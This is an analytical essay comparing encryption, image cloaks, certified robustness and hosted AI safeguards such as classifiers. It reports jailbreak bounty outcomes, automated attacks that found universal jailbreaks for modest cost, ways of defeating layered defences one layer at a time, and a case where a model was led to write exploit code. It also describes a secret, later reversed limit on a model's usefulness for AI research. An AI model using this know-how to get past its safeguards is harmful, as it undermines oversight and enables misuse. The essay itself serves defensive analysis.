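AES, one of the most widely used encryption methods, scrambles a message with a key, a random string of at least 128 bits. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible 128-bit keys. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An attacker can't tell how close a wrong guess was, because a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does. Someone cleaning a Glazed picture, by contrast, can see whether each attempt has improved it.

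The intended reader of an encrypted message also has a key that the adversary lacks. An artist can't give her audience such a key, because she wants strangers to see her work and the imitator is one of them. She could encrypt her portfolio and send the key to her clients, but then the portfolio wouldn't attract new ones. A protected picture has to look right to everyone, so a model that processed pictures as people do would interpret it correctly too.

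Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break. People trust it because cryptographers have known its full design since 1998 and have found no practical attack, which amounts to an adaptive test lasting decades. An older method, the one-time pad, has been proved secure. It shifts each letter by its own random amount, so a three-letter ciphertext could equally stand for any three-letter word. But the key must be as long as the message, and the sender can use it only once, so few people find it practical.

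Encryption is also vulnerable to retroactive attacks. Two computers have to agree on a key before they can use AES, and they have long done this with methods such as RSA. An adversary could break RSA by factoring a very large number, and in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a big enough quantum computer could do this quickly. An adversary can therefore record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it after getting such a computer, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for methods meant to resist quantum computers. Switching to them protects new messages but not those already recorded, just as updating Fawkes didn't protect old photographs.

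The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for when to worry. Let $s$ be the number of years a secret has to last, $m$ the years it will take to switch to a safer method, and $q$ the years until someone can break the current one. Some secrets will come out too early if

$$s + m > q$$

Suppose a hospital needs five years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 15. Patient records that must stay private for 30 years are in danger, but card numbers that expire in four are not. A face is more like the patient records. For the original Fawkes, $q$, the time until a working attack arrives, was effectively zero, because Fawkes already failed on recognition models that predated it.

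### Removing the information

Besides encrypting sensitive information, a defender can remove it. If someone replaces the face in a photograph with a synthetic one, no later model can recover the original face from that picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude such tools from their argument against perturbations because the tools remove identifying features, so that even a person could not recognise the subject. The tools are therefore useless to someone who wants her friends to recognise her.

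Defenders can easily mistake partial removal of information for complete removal. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov trained networks to identify people whose faces had been pixelated or blurred. Pixelation replaces each block of pixels with its average colour, and those averages still differ between people. An adversary can pixelate photographs of known people and train a network on the results. Even replacing the whole face leaves the person's clothes, companions and surroundings visible. Filtering a model's training data has a similar limit, because what remains can make the missing knowledge easier to relearn.

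### What a proof covers

Some defences of image classifiers come with a proof that no small change to a picture can fool the classifier. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The classifier's owner makes many copies of each picture, adds different random noise to each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

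Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer has at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies are classified as "dog", $R$ is about 1.16. The proof works because a small change to the picture barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so most copies of the changed picture could also have come from the original. The guarantee holds against any adversary whose change is smaller than $R$, which is called the certified radius.

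The radius is small, though. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. An ImageNet picture of the usual size contains 150,528 numbers. Changing each by 8/255, a common limit on perturbations, produces a total change of about 12, or 24 times that radius. A change of 0.5 spread evenly alters each number by only a third of one brightness level. Cropping or rotating a picture, or putting a sticker on the object in it, usually changes the picture by far more than the radius, so the theorem guarantees nothing in those cases.

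The proof is also the wrong kind for an artist, because it covers one classifier, run by the defender, against every small change an adversary might make. An artist would need a proof that one fixed change works against every model an adversary might use. The certified limits for unlearnable data fell short for this reason. An adversary could even use smoothing against the artist, because perturbations within the certified radius can't change a smoothed classifier's answer, although current radii are too small to cover the perturbations most protection tools add.

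### Changing the protection after an attack

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can replace a safeguard that fails. Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers, smaller models that read conversations and block harmful ones. It writes rules about what to allow (recipes for mustard) and what to block (recipes for mustard gas), has Claude generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on them. It can revise the rules or the examples and retrain the classifiers to deal with a new kind of attack.

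Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests it refused. Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week trying to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject.

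That week was a hard test of the defence for two reasons. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the defence couldn't use its main advantage, which is that it can be updated in response to attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version. Attackers had learned to disguise requests and answers so that neither looked harmful alone. The new classifiers therefore read the two together. A probe, which checks the model's activations and uses very little compute, screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% on for closer inspection. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*,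 it requires about 1% more compute.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on this version and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust system they evaluated, but one weakness is a small number to judge by. In the earlier version, testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield three or four on average, and one or none about one time in nine by chance. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

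The UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, has also broken such classifiers with an automated attack. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that finding universal jailbreaks took about $330 and 660,000 queries for Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries for the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. These figures exclude months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The developers of both classifiers received the results before publication and have added countermeasures.

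In June 2026 Anthropic had to publicly repair a safeguard on its new model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them.

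The 99% applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and a different technique might succeed more often. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Updates can correct that kind of error too. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced these redirections by about 85%.

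### Tries, feedback and the value of one success

A bank card's four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but a thief who gets three tries has just a 0.03% chance of guessing it. He would be certain to guess it if he had unlimited tries. An adversary who has a copy of a protected picture or a released model can try as many times as he likes without anyone seeing.

The provider of a hosted model sees every attempt. The UK AI Security Institute ran its attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says repeated blocked requests would probably get a standard account closed. If a provider closed accounts after 100 blocked requests and half of the 660,000 queries were blocked, the adversary would need 3,300 accounts. An adversary might well obtain that many, so the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations, much as Javaheri and colleagues do for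 distillation.

Providers, unlike artists, have records they can use to check whether an attack worked. SecurityWeek's Kovacs describes Anthropic's response to a researcher who claimed to have broken Fable 5. According to the company, Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the claimed outputs, the others contained only general public information, and a review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material.

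A provider could deny adversaries feedback by hiding a safeguard, but honest users would then get worse answers without knowing why. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A secret key doesn't have this drawback, because the intended reader holds it.

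How much an adversary gains from one success also varies. A single clean photograph can be enough to identify someone. Modern encrypted connections to websites normally use a new key each time, so a stolen key exposes one conversation instead of years of them. A jailbreak may unlock a single answer or a whole subject, and someone planning a complicated attack probably needs many answers.

Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks takes this into account. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools, how many tasks it works for, how much skill is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic argues that the Amazon technique was minor by this standard because older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*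 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar scale in November, modelled on the one used for software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### The protections compared

In this table, "yes" always favours the defender:

| Protection | Can the defender change it later? | Does it remove information? | Does it rest on a secret or a proof? | Does it limit tries or feedback? | Does one success do limited damage? |
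|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cloaks (Fawkes, Glaze) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Unlearnable data | No | No | Proofs for narrow cases | No | No |
| Safeguards in released weights | No | Only if the developer filtered the training data | No | No | No |
| Altered model outputs | For new outputs | Partly, if the provider deletes reasoning | Secret settings, no proof | While the adversary collects outputs, not afterwards | Partly, since copying takes many outputs |
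| Hosted classifiers | Yes | No | Secret classifier, no proof | Yes, if the provider links accounts | Yes for narrow jailbreaks, no for universal ones |
| Encryption | For new messages | No | Secret key | Unlimited tries, but no useful feedback | Yes, if each conversation has its own key |

Encryption is a stronger defence than hosted classifiers, even though hosted classifiers meet more of the conditions in the table. One condition can make up for the others if it is strong enough. Unlimited tries at breaking encryption hardly matter when each has a one in $10^{38}$ chance of success. Hosted classifiers have no single strength like that and depend on several weaker ones together, so a provider that stopped watching its traffic or updating its classifiers would lose much of the benefit. Image cloaks cannot be revoked once released, and they have no other strength that makes up for this.

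### Stronger defenders, delay and layers

AI safety is less hopeless than the comparison with image cloaks can suggest. A large AI developer usually has far more money and staff than the people trying to misuse its model, whereas an illustrator may face a company with thousands of engineers. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. The developer's advantage shrinks or disappears when the adversary is a state. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

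Delay also helps more in some areas than in others. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. If they repair their software before attackers get an equally capable model, a later jailbreak will reveal fewer flaws that attackers can still exploit. Delay helps less with biological weapons, because instructions for making them don't become obsolete in the same way.

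A hosted safeguard may only delay an adversary. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones. If so, an adversary who can't get past the hosted model's classifiers could simply wait, as the oblivious adversary does, and download a comparable model without classifiers in about a year.

Developers also combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes this as a way to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. It helps less when the safeguards tend to fail together. If each of three layers lets through one attempt in a thousand and their failures are independent, one attempt in a billion gets past all three. If the same disguise works against every layer, the rate is still one in a thousand. Even when the failures are independent, an adversary who can tell which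 layer stopped him may not need a billion tries. He can work out how to get past each layer separately, in about a thousand tries each, and combine the solutions, provided that they don't interfere with one another.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that layers can fail separately. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than either did alone. But none of those attackers was trying to fool this combination, so an adaptive adversary might find disguises that work on both.

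The UK AI Security Institute attacked the layers one at a time, using a simple existing jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals and automated search only against the classifier. The institute still recommends layers, particularly so that security doesn't depend on one component that an adversary can probe repeatedly.

### Laws and shared standards

Unlike any perturbation, the laws that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call for can apply to copies someone has already taken. In 2021 a US Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

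Enforcement is harder when the company is abroad. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 over its database of scraped faces. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The law is even weaker against a forger who trains a model at home under a false name, because someone first has to notice the imitations and find out who made them. Legal protection therefore works best against large, visible companies, which are also the ones most able to defeat a perturbation.

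Governments can also act too broadly. The export controls on Fable 5 came within days, much faster than most legislation, but they cut off every user because of a technique that Anthropic considered low-risk. Anthropic had an interest in that judgement, though researchers at the US government's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong both before and after the repair.

Developers can keep some control by releasing a model in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend giving people partial access first, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards before publishing the weights. Publication can't be undone, however, so staging doesn't help with problems that appear only afterwards. Checking who customers are can also help, and it lets a provider give vetted specialists access that it denies to others. But it excludes legitimate users who can't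 prove their credentials, and it stops working once anyone can download the model.

Voluntary measures are also weak because an adversary can choose the least careful provider. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and only $24 for Grok in its weakest subject. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It has proposed a minimum standard of defences that some developers already use, which would at least raise the cost of attacking the weakest models.
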